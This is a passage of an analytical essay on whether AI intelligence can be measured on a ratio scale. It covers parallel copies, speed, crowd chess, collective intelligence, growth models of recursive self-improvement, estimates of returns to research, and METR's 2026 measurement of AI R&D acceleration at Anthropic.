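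Independence is a strong assumption. If the copies reason identically, they all make the same mistakes, and ten of them succeed 5% of the time, the same as one. Language models usually include some randomness, so two copies rarely give exactly the same answer, but they can still fail on the same problems. Suppose a model cannot solve 90% of the problems in some field and has a 50% chance of solving each of the rest. Its average success rate is again 5%, but ten tries raise it to only about 10%, and more tries add almost nothing.

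In six attempts at each of METR's roughly two-hour tasks, GPT-5 always solved about a third of the tasks and always failed about another third. This suggests that retries help on some real tasks more than others. With enough retries, GPT-5 would solve at least two-thirds of these tasks, up from about half on a single attempt. How many more it would solve is unclear, because a task with a 10% chance of success produces six failures in a row 53% of the time, so some of the tasks that look impossible may only be difficult.

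A team of different models should share fewer blind spots than copies of one model, but this may not help much either. For a typical pair of the nine models that translated mathematics into Lean, the two together would have completed only two more of the 341 tasks than the stronger model alone.

Repeated tries also require a way to recognise the right answer. In mathematics a computer can check a proof, so one success among a thousand failures is enough. When nobody can check the answers, the copies could vote. If eleven independent voters each have a 60% chance of being right on a yes-or-no question, the majority is right 75% of the time. If each has only a 40% chance, the majority is right 25% of the time, so adding voters makes the result worse.

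### Crowds against chess champions

In 1999 Garry Kasparov, then the world's leading chess player, played a game over the internet against a "World Team" that chose its moves by vote. More than 50,000 people took part, and about 5,000 voted on a typical move. Four young chess stars suggested moves to them. Kasparov won after 62 moves and four months, and said he had never put so much effort into a game.

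Yudkowsky used the game as evidence that human minds combine badly. He estimated that the voters on a typical move together had about 10<sup>18</sup> synapses (connections between neurons), while Kasparov had about 10<sup>14</sup>. He accepted that the team played far better than its best individual members. But the players could share ideas only by talking, and they couldn't copy each other's skill.

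The comparison is weaker than those numbers suggest. As Yudkowsky noted, many of the voters were not good enough to contribute much. He later added in a footnote that Kasparov had apparently been reading the World Team's online discussions during the game. The team also had an advantage, since many of its members used chess programs.

Organisation also seems to have mattered more than numbers. Irina Krush, one of the four advisers, was 15 and already the US women's champion. She recorded the moves people suggested and the replies that refuted them, which saved others from repeating the analysis. The voters chose her recommendation on every move from the 10th to the 50th, so the crowd worked more like one strong player with many assistants than like 5,000 equal minds.

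More recent games have had mixed results. In 2024 Viswanathan Anand, a former world champion, beat about 70,000 players, according to Paul, in *143,000 people teamed up to tie the world's top chess player*. The following year, more than 143,000 players, helped by five coaches, drew with Magnus Carlsen, the world's top-ranked player. They played a version of chess that shuffles the back-row pieces at the start, so memorised openings were little use. TarjeiJS, in *Magnus Carlsen Held To Draw By 143,000 Players*, reports that on the fifth move 35% of the crowd voted for a blunder that would have lost a piece, and a better move won by only 700 votes.

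These games do not provide a value for λ, because each was a single game with different players, coaches and rules. One reader of Yudkowsky's *New report*, the blog post that announced his paper, proposed a better test, in which teams of two, three and four players with known ratings would play many games against individuals and each other. Each team would earn an Elo rating, and the amount by which it exceeded its members' ratings would show how much the extra players had added. In the same discussion, a commenter guessed that teams of up to five people scale almost in proportion to their size, while much larger ones do far worse. Another said this is because the 5,001st player will probably spend most of the time on moves that somebody else has already considered.

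### Is there a *g* for groups?

Psychologists have also looked for a group equivalent of *g*. In 2010 Anita Woolley and colleagues gave groups of two to five people a range of tasks, such as visual puzzles, brainstorming and negotiation. Groups that did well on one task tended to do well on the others, as individuals do on mental tests. According to *A recipe for dyadic collective intelligence for well-structured tasks* (2025), a single factor accounted for 43–44% of the variance among 192 groups. The factor, which psychologists call *c*, correlated at only 0.15 with the average intelligence of a group's members. Groups scored higher when members took more equal turns in conversation and were better at reading emotions from photographs of eyes.

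If this is right, ten geniuses could make a mediocre team. But other researchers have had trouble reproducing the finding. *g versus c* (Rowe, Hattie and Hester, 2021) reviewed 14 studies. Every attempt involving Woolley or her co-authors found the factor, while every independent attempt failed at least in part. Across 857 groups, *c* correlated at 0.26 with performance on a separate task. Members' average IQ correlated at 0.06, but that figure came from only five samples, and earlier reviews of group performance had found 0.28.

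The later evidence is also divided. *High-performing teams* (Rowe, Hattie and Munro, 2024) describes an analysis in which Woolley and her colleagues combined 22 of their own studies, covering 1,356 groups. Scores on different tasks correlated at 0.27 on average, and *c* again accounted for 44% of the variance. The 44% is less impressive than it sounds, because five tasks with correlations of only 0.27 would already give a first principal component of about 42%. In studies by Bates and Gupta, members' IQs explained around 80% of the differences between groups. In the experiment reported in *High-performing teams*, two factors fitted better than one, but this is weak evidence because there were only 29 groups.

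Even if *c* were well established, it would only rank groups against each other. Measuring how much more a group can do than one of its members would require giving the same tasks to individuals and to groups of different sizes.

### Ten thousand agents on one problem

In September 2026, OpenAI put thousands of AI agents to work on a single problem about the Navier–Stokes equations, which describe how fluids move. Mathematicians had wondered for about 90 years whether a flow that starts smoothly can reach infinite speed in a finite time. The agents proved that it can when a smooth outside force acts on the fluid, which solved one of the seven Millennium Prize Problems.

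OpenAI's *On the Navier–Stokes Millennium Prize Problem* (2026) describes how its agents found the proof. OpenAI divided them into groups whose members could communicate with each other, and asked some groups to prove that flows stay smooth and others to prove the opposite. Nearly 100 agents first solved a related problem about the Euler equations, which describe fluids without friction, in about 50 hours. OpenAI then moved agents from other problems to Navier–Stokes and gave them the Euler solution. It also used its coding tool, Codex, to collect the most useful ideas from each group and pass them to others. A group of about 10,000 agents found the proof 88 hours after the first agents had started, and checking it by computer took another 17 hours.

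The agents working on Navier–Stokes sent 2.7 million messages and wrote about 130 billion tokens. If 10,000 agents had run for the full 88 hours, each would have written about 41 tokens a second and sent a message roughly every 20 minutes. A single agent at the same speed would have needed 880,000 hours, or about a century, to write as much. The copies saved a great deal of time if all their output was necessary. But if most of it was duplication or dead ends that one agent would have avoided, a smaller group might have been nearly as fast.

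The run doesn't show how much of the result came from the number of agents and how much from the quality of the model. The agents used a new internal model that OpenAI calls "significantly more capable" than GPT-6 Astra, and OpenAI replaced it with a further-trained version partway through. The Euler result doesn't separate the two effects either, because that problem was easier and its solution became a starting point for the second problem. Separating them would require giving the same problem, with the same hints, to 100, 1,000 and 10,000 copies of one model, and then to 10,000 copies of an older model, but OpenAI's account doesn't include such a comparison.

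Some indirect evidence suggests that quality mattered. OpenAI could already run thousands of copies of its older models, and the problem had remained open. But the company may never have spent this much on the problem before. According to Quanta Magazine's *AI Has Solved One of Math's $1 Million Millennium Prize Problems*, Sébastien Bubeck of OpenAI put the computing cost at several million dollars.

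The agents also started from human ideas. Quanta Magazine reports that the proof relied heavily on work by two mathematicians, Diego Córdoba and Luis Martínez-Zoroa. While most of their field relied on computer simulations, they developed a way to build a flow that reaches infinite speed by combining infinitely many well-behaved layers. Their construction needed an outside force that was not smooth. The remaining step was to make that force smooth, which ten thousand agents did in 88 hours.

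A dispute over credit makes it even harder to say what the agents contributed. Tristan Buckmaster of New York University and Levent Alpöge of Anthropic had announced results on closely related problems 12 hours earlier. OpenAI says it began work after hearing a rumour that somebody had solved two Millennium Prize Problems, and that it later connected the rumour to Buckmaster and Alpöge. Buckmaster suggested that OpenAI's researchers or agents might have had access to the work he and Alpöge did with OpenAI's models. OpenAI denies that anyone saw their work before its release, but says it cannot rule out that anonymised data from their use of its products helped to improve its models. Axios' *OpenAI's historic math solution overshadowed by credit controversy* (2026) raises the wider question of whether researchers can safely use AI companies' tools for unpublished work. Even if OpenAI is right,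 the rumour was useful because it suggested that a famous problem might be within reach.

### One mind running faster

Davis objected to Bostrom's claim that a machine with human intelligence could become superintelligent just by getting bigger and faster. He wrote that running faster only saves time. If machine B runs ten times as fast as machine A, A can still do anything B can do, but it takes ten times as long.

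MIRI replied that saving time is the ability that worries Bostrom. It cited his point that transistors switch more than a million times faster than neurons fire. A community of AI scientists that thought a million times faster than people would make about 115 years of intellectual progress in an hour and about 2,700 years in a day. Somebody who went back a thousand years with modern knowledge and technology might well dominate that world, and the AI scientists would gain a similar lead within hours.

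Davis is right that speed doesn't add to the problems a mind could eventually solve. But people have deadlines, rivals and limited lifetimes. If one machine would take a week to find a proof and another would take 20,000 years, only the first could provide it in practice. Speed is also central to the idea of an intelligence explosion, which is a claim about how soon things will happen.

The figure of a million is harder to defend. A transistor that switches a million times faster than a neuron fires does not make a thought a million times faster, because one thought may take an enormous number of switches. On the same rough assumptions, the agents in OpenAI's run wrote about 41 tokens, or about 30 words, a second, which is around twelve times as fast as people talk. They also worked day and night, which adds to their advantage but still leaves it far below a factor of a million.

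Faster thinking also speeds up only the thinking part of the work. If a research project is 90% thinking and 10% waiting for experiments, even infinitely fast thinking would make it only ten times faster. MIRI acknowledges this problem, giving the example of a discovery that first requires building a huge particle accelerator.

Yudkowsky argues that thinking is the bottleneck in most fields. Most laboratories close at night so that researchers can sleep, which would make no sense if equipment were the limit. Astronomy is an exception, because astronomers schedule every minute on their telescopes and thinking twice as fast would not get them observations any sooner. At the other extreme, mathematicians need hardly any equipment.

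His argument is stronger for a modest speed-up than for a huge one. If a laboratory uses its equipment for eight hours a day, researchers who worked three times as fast could use it around the clock. Beyond that speed, the equipment would limit their progress. Yudkowsky expects fast thinkers to respond by building better instruments, but accepts that this takes longer than rewriting a program. AI research falls between mathematics and astronomy, because testing a new idea often means training a model, which takes computing power as well as thought.

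"Ten times" is clearest when it refers to speed. Time has a true zero, so if two minds do the same work to the same standard, we can measure how long each takes and calculate the ratio. The ratio may differ from one task to another, and it doesn't exist for a task that only one of them can finish.

### What no number of copies could do

A thought experiment from Yudkowsky suggests that better thinking is more than faster thinking, even though any computer program is a series of simple steps that a patient person with enough paper could carry out by hand. He considers someone who will never understand linear algebra but who lives forever and never gets bored. In principle this person could simulate von Neumann's brain on paper. They still wouldn't understand linear algebra, though the simulated von Neumann would.

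The simulation would also be far too slow. Yudkowsky roughly estimates that one brain does 10<sup>16</sup> operations a second. At that rate, a person doing one operation a second would need about 300 million years to simulate one second of von Neumann's thought. So "No number of copies could solve it" has to mean that they couldn't solve it in any time that matters. In that sense the difference in quality is real, even if an immortal with unlimited paper could overcome it.

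In some cases we can measure a difference in the quality of thinking by how much extra speed would make up for it. Kasparov considered about two chess moves a second and could compete with the computer Deep Blue, which considered at least a hundred million times as many. In their match, that extra speed roughly made up for Kasparov's better judgment. This figure applies only to chess and to those two players. No amount of speed would enable a dog to beat Kasparov, and a better-designed program needs far less speed than Deep Blue did.

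Even this method fails when the weaker mind has no chance of solving a problem. If von Neumann would solve a problem 1% of the time and a machine would solve it 10% of the time, the machine's chance is ten times as high. But if his chance is zero, the ratio is undefined. We can then say only that the machine is ahead on that problem, or ahead overall if it does at least as well as he does on every other problem.

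| Reading of "ten von Neumanns" | What to measure | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Ten copies | Number of minds, or their output on a given task | A ratio: ten minds, but less than ten times the output if λ is below 1 |
| Ten times the speed | Time to finish the same work | A ratio, for work that both can finish |
| As productive as ten | Output on a given task in a given time | A ratio, if the output can be counted, but a different one for each task |
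| Solves what no number of copies could | Which problems each can solve | A ranking at most |

These ratios compare numbers of minds, hours or finished work, which all have a true zero, rather than intelligence itself. Someone who calls a machine "ten times smarter" and means one of these ratios can make a definite, testable claim by naming the task and the unit, but there is no such number for better thinking.

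Bostrom also distinguishes what each form can do directly from what it can do indirectly. Many copies of a mind, or a faster version of it, might not solve a problem that requires a better mind, but they might design the better mind that solves it. Measurable increases in number or speed might therefore lead to a difference in quality that nobody can quantify. How many copies or how much speed that would take depends on how quickly AI research gets harder as it advances.

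## Mathematical models of self-improvement and the quantity that grows in them

When AI systems do AI research, each advance gives them more capacity for research but leaves them with harder problems. Whether progress speeds up or slows down depends on which effect is stronger. Most attempts to work this out start from the equation

d*A*/d*t* = *k* × *A*<sup>*r*</sup>

where *A* is the quantity that grows, d*A*/d*t* is its rate of growth, *k* is a constant, and *r* sets how strongly *A* affects its own growth. If *r* is 0, *A* has no effect and grows in a straight line. If *r* is 1, doubling *A* makes it grow twice as fast, so growth is exponential. If *r* is 2, doubling *A* makes it grow four times as fast. The following values start from 1, with *k* also equal to 1:

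| Time | 0 | 0.5 | 0.9 | 0.99 | 1 | 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| *r* = 0 | 1 | 1.5 | 1.9 | 1.99 | 2 | 3 |
| *r* = ½ | 1 | 1.56 | 2.10 | 2.24 | 2.25 | 4 |
| *r* = 1 | 1 | 1.65 | 2.46 | 2.69 | 2.72 | 7.39 |
| *r* = 2 | 1 | 2 | 10 | 100 | infinite | |

In the bottom row, *A* passes every finite level before time 1, so its growth is singular. Each doubling takes 2<sup>1−*r*</sup> times as long as the one before. If *r* is above 1, the doublings get shorter by a fixed proportion, so infinitely many of them fit into a finite time and growth is always singular. If *r* is below 1, the doublings get longer, and growth is slower than exponential.

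People who use such equations generally expect them to fit for a while and then fail, as happened with world population. Over the past million years, the population's growth rate was roughly proportional to its size, which corresponds to an *r* of about 2. Thorstad mentions a famous 1960 model in which this pattern produced an infinite population by 2026. Growth slowed instead, and there are now about eight billion people. The equation fit the long acceleration fairly well but could not be used to predict when it would end.

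### A workforce made of software

Recent models of self-improvement mostly build on an equation that the economist Charles Jones published in 1995:

d*A*/d*t* = *δ* × *L*<sup>λ</sup> × *A*<sup>1−β</sup>

Here *A* is the level of technology, *L* is the number of researchers, *δ* is a constant, and λ is the parallel-work discount. The new term, β, measures how quickly ideas get harder to find. If β were 0, a fixed group of researchers would improve technology by the same percentage every year. If β is 0.4, each doubling of *A* cuts that percentage by about a quarter, so a fixed number of researchers can't sustain exponential growth. Jones thought technology had grown exponentially because the population had.

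AI could change this because better technology would itself supply more researchers. *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions*, by Toby Ord of Oxford University, explains how. Let *A* be the efficiency of AI systems, meaning how much research they do with a given amount of computing power. If *C* is the computing power available, the AI workforce is

*L* = *C* × *A*

Putting this into Jones's equation gives

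d*A*/d*t* = *δ* × *C*<sup>λ</sup> × *A*<sup>1+λ−β</sup>

With a fixed stock of chips, *C* is constant and the equation reduces to the first one, with *r* = 1 + λ − β. Growth is singular if λ is greater than β, meaning that the benefit of a larger workforce outweighs the increasing difficulty of the problems.

Suppose λ is 0.6. If β is 0.4, then *r* is 1.2 and each doubling takes about 13% less time than the last. If β is 0.8, then *r* is 0.8 and each doubling takes about 15% more. The difference soon becomes enormous, even if the first doubling takes a year in every case:

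| | β = 0.4 | β = 0.6 | β = 0.8 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Time to grow about a thousandfold | 5.8 years | 10 years | 20 years |
| Time to grow about a millionfold | 7.2 years | 20 years | 101 years |
| Time to become infinite | 7.7 years | never | never |

This model describes a growing workforce. If efficiency doubles, the same chips can run twice as many AI researchers of the same ability. This does not require a scale of intelligence, so the objection that intelligence is not one quantity does not apply to the model.

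### What the workforce model leaves out

The model assumes that AI can already do all the research that people do, and that extra researchers can substitute for better ones. Tadepalli (2026), in *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion*, points out that the standard equation implies that enough first-year computer-science students would do better AI research than Alec Radford, who led the development of OpenAI's original GPT models. Tadepalli finds this implausible.

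Ord regards the workforce model as something of a lower bound, because AI researchers could also work on making AI more intelligent, and would presumably do so when that helped more. This is reasonable as a lower bound on the speed of progress. But a trillion AI researchers of ordinary ability might still not amount to Good's ultraintelligent machine, and we can't tell from the equation whether they would design one.

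*Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025) has the same gap. It measures AI research effort by the number of human researchers needed to match it. Efficiency in running models has improved about tenfold a year and the amount of hardware for running them has grown about 2.5-fold a year, so an AI workforce could grow about 25-fold a year, while human research effort grows less than 5%. The paper doesn't estimate the further gains from systems more capable than people, though it notes that the best researchers in some fields can be hundreds of times more productive than their peers.

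Tadepalli's own model adds a second quantity, capability, which is the share of research tasks that AI can do. If only efficiency improves, the tasks that people must still do soon slow the research down. If only capability improves, the same computing power is spread over more tasks. An explosion requires both to improve fast enough.

To estimate how quickly capability improves, Tadepalli uses METR's time horizon and assumes that a model can do every research task shorter than its horizon and none longer. With further assumptions about the lengths of research tasks, each doubling of the horizon automates about 60% of the work still left to people. The result is a share of tasks, not an intelligence score, but the method still puts all research tasks in a single order of difficulty. GPT-5's uneven results on METR's two-hour tasks suggest that this order is only approximate.

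### Estimates of the returns

Economists usually report the ratio λ/β, called the returns to research, instead of *r*. It is the number of times efficiency doubles when the total research done so far doubles. The ratio is 1.5 in the example where β is 0.4 and 0.75 in the one where β is 0.8. Like *r*, it has to exceed 1 for an explosion. According to Epoch AI's *Do the Returns to Software R&D Point Towards a Singularity?*, the researcher Ajeya Cotra calls the outcome "foom" above that threshold and "fizzle" below it.

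If efficiency and research effort have both grown steadily, the returns are the ratio of their growth rates. Tadepalli estimates that the efficiency of AI models rises about 2.51-fold a year, while the staff of leading AI companies grows about 2.36-fold. The returns are then the ratio of the logarithms of these numbers, which is 1.07.

Others have used the same approach with different data. Eth and Davidson (2025), in *Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?*, compared software progress in several fields with the growing number of researchers. Davidson and Houlden (2025), in *How quick and big would a software intelligence explosion be?*, relied on computer vision, while Erdil, Besiroglu and Ho (2024), in *Estimating Idea Production*, studied computer chess, among other fields. Ho and Whitfill (2025), in *The software intelligence explosion debate needs experiments*,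 made estimates for language models and computer vision. Tadepalli collects the results:

| Source | Evidence | Central estimate | Range |
|---|---|---|---|
| Eth and Davidson | Several fields | | 1 to 4 |
| Davidson and Houlden | Computer vision | 1.2 | 0.4 to 3.6 |
| Erdil and colleagues | Computer chess | 0.83 | 0.53 to 1.12 |
| Ho and Whitfill | Language models | 1.89 | 1.07 to 3.21 |
| Ho and Whitfill | Computer vision | 1.26 | 0.73 to 2.09 |
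| Tadepalli | AI models | 1.07 | 0.45 to 2.52 |

Most of the central estimates are above 1, but most of the ranges include values well below 1. The estimates also come from a time when people did nearly all the research. Ho and Whitfill argue that the data are weak and that the models may have the wrong form, so they call for experiments.

Tadepalli ran 200,000 simulations with different plausible values. In 49% of them, both capability and efficiency improved fast enough for an explosion. Tadepalli warns that the 49% figure is not the probability of an explosion, because the result depends heavily on how fast efficiency is improving, and published estimates of that rate differ by a factor of about ten. An explosion occurred in none of the simulations in the slowest fifth for efficiency growth and in 85% of those in the fastest fifth.

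These figures cover software only. Forethought's *Once AI research is automated, will AI progress accelerate?* also considers hardware. It gives software about a 50% chance of sustaining acceleration by itself, compared with about 65% for better chip technology and about 80% for making more chips, though these percentages are judgements. In *When Does Automating AI Research Produce Explosive Growth?*, Davidson, Halperin and colleagues (2026) modelled how progress in one kind of research helps others and how economic growth pays for more research. In a simple simulation, fully automating software research and automating 5% of the work elsewhere led to a singularity within six years.

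### Whether computing power is a bottleneck

Most of these estimates treat research as if it required only thinking. But AI researchers also need computing power for experiments, and an explosion in software alone would not give them more chips. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues, 2026) cites an estimate that in 2024 OpenAI used about 90% of its research and development computing power for experiments and about 10% for final training runs. If thinking can't replace experiments, a hundred times as many AI researchers sharing the same chips might achieve little more than the original group.

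Nobody knows how far thinking can replace experiments. The main attempt to measure this compared how companies responded to changes in the relative prices of labour and computing power, and Cunningham and colleagues describe it as inconclusive. They suggest giving research teams random amounts of labour and computing power. A cheaper method would be to ask managers how much more progress they would make with twice the researchers, twice the computing power, or both.

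Eth and Davidson reply that better algorithms have also reduced the compute each experiment needs, so the same chips can run more of them. This works for experiments that can stay the same size, but it is less convincing for ideas that researchers can only test on the largest models, since companies tend to use efficiency gains to train better models rather than to spend less on training.

There is some evidence that algorithms and computing power depend on each other in this way. Cunningham and colleagues cite estimates that algorithmic progress in the first stage of training has been about 2.5-fold a year for the largest models but only 1.5-fold for small ones. They illustrate the extreme case with the formula

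capability = min(*A*, *T*) × *T*

where *T* is the computing power used in training and min(*A*, *T*) is whichever of *A* and *T* is smaller. If *T* stays at 100, raising *A* from 10 to 100 raises capability from 1,000 to 10,000. Raising *A* further, to 1,000 or a million, adds nothing. Real algorithms are probably less dependent on scale than this, but an estimate made while computing power was growing quickly may be too optimistic about what would happen if it stopped.

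Companies could also use the revenue from better AI to buy more chips. The simulation by Davidson and colleagues allows for this feedback, which would be slower than feedback from better software because companies would need to build factories and power stations.

### A scale that cancels out

Cunningham and colleagues put capability back into the feedback loop, measuring it with Epoch AI's index, the ECI. In their model, better algorithms raise a model's ECI score, and a higher score makes AI research more productive. They assume the returns to research are about 1, so progress accelerates by itself only if each doubling of efficiency leads to a doubling of research effort.

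In past data, doubling efficiency raised the ECI score by about 4.5 points. Those 4.5 points would therefore have to roughly double research effort, or raise it by about 15% per point. Cunningham and colleagues estimate the actual gain at about 9% per point, based on Anthropic engineers' reports of their own productivity. At that rate, 4.5 points raise research effort by only about half. They consider the reported productivity gain an overestimate, but they also think the effect of each point is increasing.

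This calculation doesn't depend on the ECI's units. If we relabel the scale so that every old point counts as two, doubling efficiency adds nine points instead of 4.5, but each point has half the effect on research, so the total is the same. If we stretch the scale unevenly, the two changes still cancel at each level. We can therefore ask whether AI is speeding up its own research without agreeing on what a unit of intelligence is, but whether capability itself is accelerating does depend on the scale.

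The calculation still treats capability as one number, which a critic could dispute. Cunningham and colleagues also consider a version with a narrow capability, useful for improving algorithms, and a broad one, useful in the rest of the economy. Only the narrow capability affects whether the loop accelerates, so AI could improve its own algorithms ever faster while its usefulness for anything else grows only slowly.

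### What a change of scale can't remove

Taking logarithms turns exponential growth into a straight line, but Ord shows that it can't remove a singularity. Suppose *A* grows as in the row with *r* = 2, and compare it with its base-10 logarithm:

| Time | 0 | 0.9 | 0.99 | 0.999 | 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| *A* | 1 | 10 | 100 | 1,000 | infinite |
| Logarithm of *A* | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | infinite |

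The logarithm grows much more slowly, but it still passes every finite level before time 1. More generally, if two measures can only rise without limit together, and one becomes infinite on some date, the other does too. People who disagree about whether to measure AI by a score or its logarithm can therefore agree about whether its growth is singular.

The result does not apply if one of the measures has an upper bound. Replacing *I* with *I*/(1 + *I*) removes the singularity from Bostrom's equation because the new score cannot exceed 1. Anyone who predicts singular growth in intelligence therefore needs a reason to prefer an unbounded scale. The reason is clear for efficiency, because its scale counts work done, but nobody has given one for intelligence that everyone accepts.

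Some measures can also become infinite without anything dramatic happening. Suppose an AI system makes ten mistakes per 1,000 tasks, and its developers reduce this by one mistake each month. The average number of tasks per mistake starts at 100, rises to 200 after five months and 1,000 after nine, and becomes infinite after ten, when the system no longer makes mistakes on those tasks. Over the same period, the system's reliability rises in a straight line from 99% to 100%.

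Ord compares this to the edge of a black hole, where Karl Schwarzschild's 1916 equations contain an infinity. Physicists took decades to establish that the infinity came from the choice of coordinates. Ord thinks METR's time horizon is also a little like the time between mistakes. A model with an infinite horizon could do tasks like those in METR's test perfectly at any length, but it might still be less creative than a person or need far more examples to learn something new.

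### The time each generation takes

The equations treat improvement as continuous, but AI systems improve in steps, because a company has to train a new model before that model can help with the next one. Ord calls the time each step takes the generation time, and shows that it determines whether growth can be singular, meaning that it reaches infinity in a finite time.

With *r* = 2, continuous growth from 1 becomes infinite at time 1. Now suppose that the system improves once a year, each time adding *A*<sup>2</sup> to its current level. The levels are

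1, 2, 6, 42, 1,806, 3,263,442

and so on. This is much faster than exponential growth, but the level is finite in every year. However large the improvements are, a finite number of them cannot add up to infinity.

Shortening the steps can make the level infinite in a finite time, which larger improvements alone can't do. Suppose each step adds 1 to the level, and the first takes six months, the second three months, the third a month and a half, and so on. Infinitely many steps then fit into a year, so the level becomes infinite by the end of it. But the steps have to shorten quickly enough. If they take a year, half a year, a third of a year, a quarter of a year and so on, their total length grows without limit, so there is no singularity.

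Ord doubts that generation times can get close to zero. An AI agent might rewrite the software around it in seconds, but designing a better method for the first stage of training takes months, and replacing the machines that make today's most advanced chips could take decades. The fastest loops improve only a small part of the system and would probably run out of improvements if the rest stayed the same.

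He therefore thinks an explosion would plausibly go through several phases. Progress would start as exponential growth at the speed of human research. It would become faster than exponential while AI shortened the generation time, then settle into exponential growth at machine speed. Finally, it would level off as the systems approached some limit, which might be well below the best possible intelligence, for example because the systems lacked the data to learn certain skills.

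So rising growth rates don't prove that a singularity is coming. If *A* grew by 10% in the first month, 20% in the second, 30% in the third and so on, it would increase about 310-fold in a year but never become infinite. Measurements over a short period can't settle the question either, since the growth rate might change later. For the same reason, the estimated returns of 1.07 are evidence about recent years but not about the next thousandfold improvement.

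Growth can be dangerous without reaching infinity in a finite time. Ord notes that if AI only made research ten times as fast, the world would get a decade of progress every year, even though the growth curve would keep the same shape.

### Several abilities instead of one

The workforce model uses a single efficiency for all research, but AI may speed up some kinds of work much more than others. Suppose coding takes up half the time in a research project. If AI makes coding ten times faster and nothing else changes, the project takes 0.5/10 + 0.5 = 0.55 of its original time, so it is only about 1.8 times faster. Even instant coding would make it only twice as fast.

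The same calculation works for any number of abilities. In the following example, coding takes up 50% of the time, choosing ideas 20% and running experiments 30%:

| Coding | Choosing ideas | Running experiments | Whole project |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 times faster | No change | No change | 1.8 times faster |
| 100 times faster | No change | No change | 2.0 times faster |
| 10 times faster | 10 times faster | No change | 2.7 times faster |
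| 10 times faster | 10 times faster | 10 times faster | 10 times faster |

Correlations between abilities matter for growth here. If all the abilities improve together, one number describes the speed-up well. Otherwise, the overall speed depends increasingly on the ability that lags behind. Cunningham and colleagues expect this to produce "growth spurts", in which AI quickly improves the parts of its training process that it is good at improving and then stalls. Some parts also have little room for improvement. For instance, a program that uses a chip at half its full capacity can at most double its speed.

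Abilities can also improve each other. Suppose *X* and *Y* are two abilities that grow according to

d*X*/d*t* = *X*<sup>*s*</sup> × *Y*<sup>*a*</sup>

d*Y*/d*t* = *Y*<sup>*s*</sup> × *X*<sup>*b*</sup>

where *s* is how strongly each ability helps itself, and *a* and *b* are how strongly they help each other. If *s* is below 1, neither ability could explode by itself. The two together will explode if

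*s* + √(*a* × *b*) > 1

Let *s* be 0.5. If *a* and *b* are both 0.8, the total is 1.3 and the abilities explode together. If *b* drops to 0.2 while *a* stays at 0.8, the total is 0.9 and growth gradually slows. This is a simple case of a condition that Davidson and colleagues derived for networks of mutually reinforcing inputs, and a mathematical version of Hanson's loop of tools. The explosion involves two quantities, which don't have to be combined into one.

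Each ability still needs its own ratio scale, because the exponents apply to percentage changes. But nobody knows how to build such a scale for an ability like choosing good ideas.

### Thorstad's objections

Thorstad grants that general intelligence is a coherent idea and that machines may approach the human level, so most of his argument would still need an answer even if we had a perfect intelligence test. He thinks the burden of proof is on anyone who predicts that very fast growth will continue through many orders of magnitude.

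Thorstad's main objection is that good ideas become harder to find. He compares research to fishing in a pond, where the easily caught fish go first. In the 1950s, each billion dollars of drug research, adjusted for inflation, led to more than 40 approved drugs in the United States, but by the 2000s it led to less than one. Thorstad argues that AI systems doing research would face the same problem, because the remaining ideas are harder to find no matter who looks for them.

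The growth models already include diminishing returns as β. They allow an explosion only if the workforce grows fast enough to overcome them, so evidence of diminishing returns is not enough to rule one out. Moore's law, the regular doubling of the number of transistors on a chip, is an example. Thorstad notes that the productivity of chip research fell 18-fold between 1971 and 2014. Since the pace of improvement stayed about the same, research effort must have risen about 18-fold, or just over four doublings. Over the same period, at one doubling every two years, the number of transistors doubled about 21 times. Each doubling of effort therefore went with about five doublings of transistors, so the returns were about 5, well above the threshold of 1.

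This shows that a field can have steeply falling research productivity and still have returns high enough for an explosion, if its products could do the research. It does not mean that chips could have caused one. Transistors did not do the research, new chip factories cost billions of dollars, and many forecasters think that Moore's law is ending or has already ended.

Thorstad's second major objection is about bottlenecks. If a tenth of a process can't become faster, the whole can speed up at most tenfold. But AI may learn to do most of that work, and if only a hundredth is left, the limit rises to a hundredfold. Davidson and colleagues find that bottlenecks do not prevent explosive growth if AI takes over tasks quickly enough. Thorstad could reply that some of the work, such as building factories or waiting for experiments, may never become much faster. That would limit the speed-up, though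 even a tenfold one would be an enormous change.

He also argues that exponential increases in computing power have brought at best linear gains in performance. His examples include chess and Go ratings, weather prediction and protein folding. If intelligence follows the same pattern, it can grow exponentially only if computing power grows faster than exponentially. He challenges defenders to find plausible measures that show exponential gains.

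This objection depends on the choice of scale more than the others do. Linear gains in Elo are exponential gains in playing strength, as Ord also points out, and METR's time horizon, published after Thorstad's paper, grows exponentially. These trends do not show whether intelligence itself grows linearly or exponentially. An argument could avoid this problem by comparing how much research AI can do with how much the next improvement requires, as analyses of the returns to research do.

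Finally, Thorstad argues that physical limits will eventually stop any such process. The transistors in the best chips are already only about ten times as wide as an atom, and engineers can put only so much energy through a circuit before it overheats. Ord also expects limits of this kind, but the growth equations do not determine where they are. An explosion that stopped after a thousandfold gain in efficiency could look the same at first as one that stopped after a millionfold gain.

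## What has been measured inside AI companies

Researchers have to measure how much AI already speeds up AI research, and whether it speeds up all of that research or only parts of it, because the growth equations don't determine either. The best evidence comes from inside the companies that build the models. In autumn 2026 Anthropic let outsiders examine its internal data, and OpenAI published some of its own.

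### METR's eleven weeks at Anthropic

From 12 August to 29 October 2026, METR had the equivalent of about two and a half full-time people working at Anthropic. They saw benchmark scores for unreleased models and figures on computing power, staffing and AI use, and held about fifteen interviews. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) concludes that Anthropic is probably improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it was between March 2024 and October 2025. METR would not be surprised if the true figure were closer to 1.3 times or 3 times.

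The main published measurement uses AECI, Anthropic's internal version of the ECI. According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), scores have risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. Other methods of analysis gave figures from 1.1 to 2.9. When METR included models from all developers, the figure fell to 1.4. Rodriguez's *Is Anthropic on the cusp of RSI?* gives METR's two possible explanations for the lower figure. Anthropic may have been catching up with its rivals, or its models may be less tuned to the tests than its rivals' models.

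The "twice as fast" figure also depends partly on the scale. Suppose a company's ECI score rises in a straight line, at the 0.55 units a year that Ho and colleagues found. On the exponential version of the scale, which fits the benchmark scores equally well, its average pace over the last 12 months would be about twice that of the previous 19 months. A sudden bend would still appear after any smooth rescaling, though, so the finding depends on how sharply Anthropic's line steepened around October 2025.

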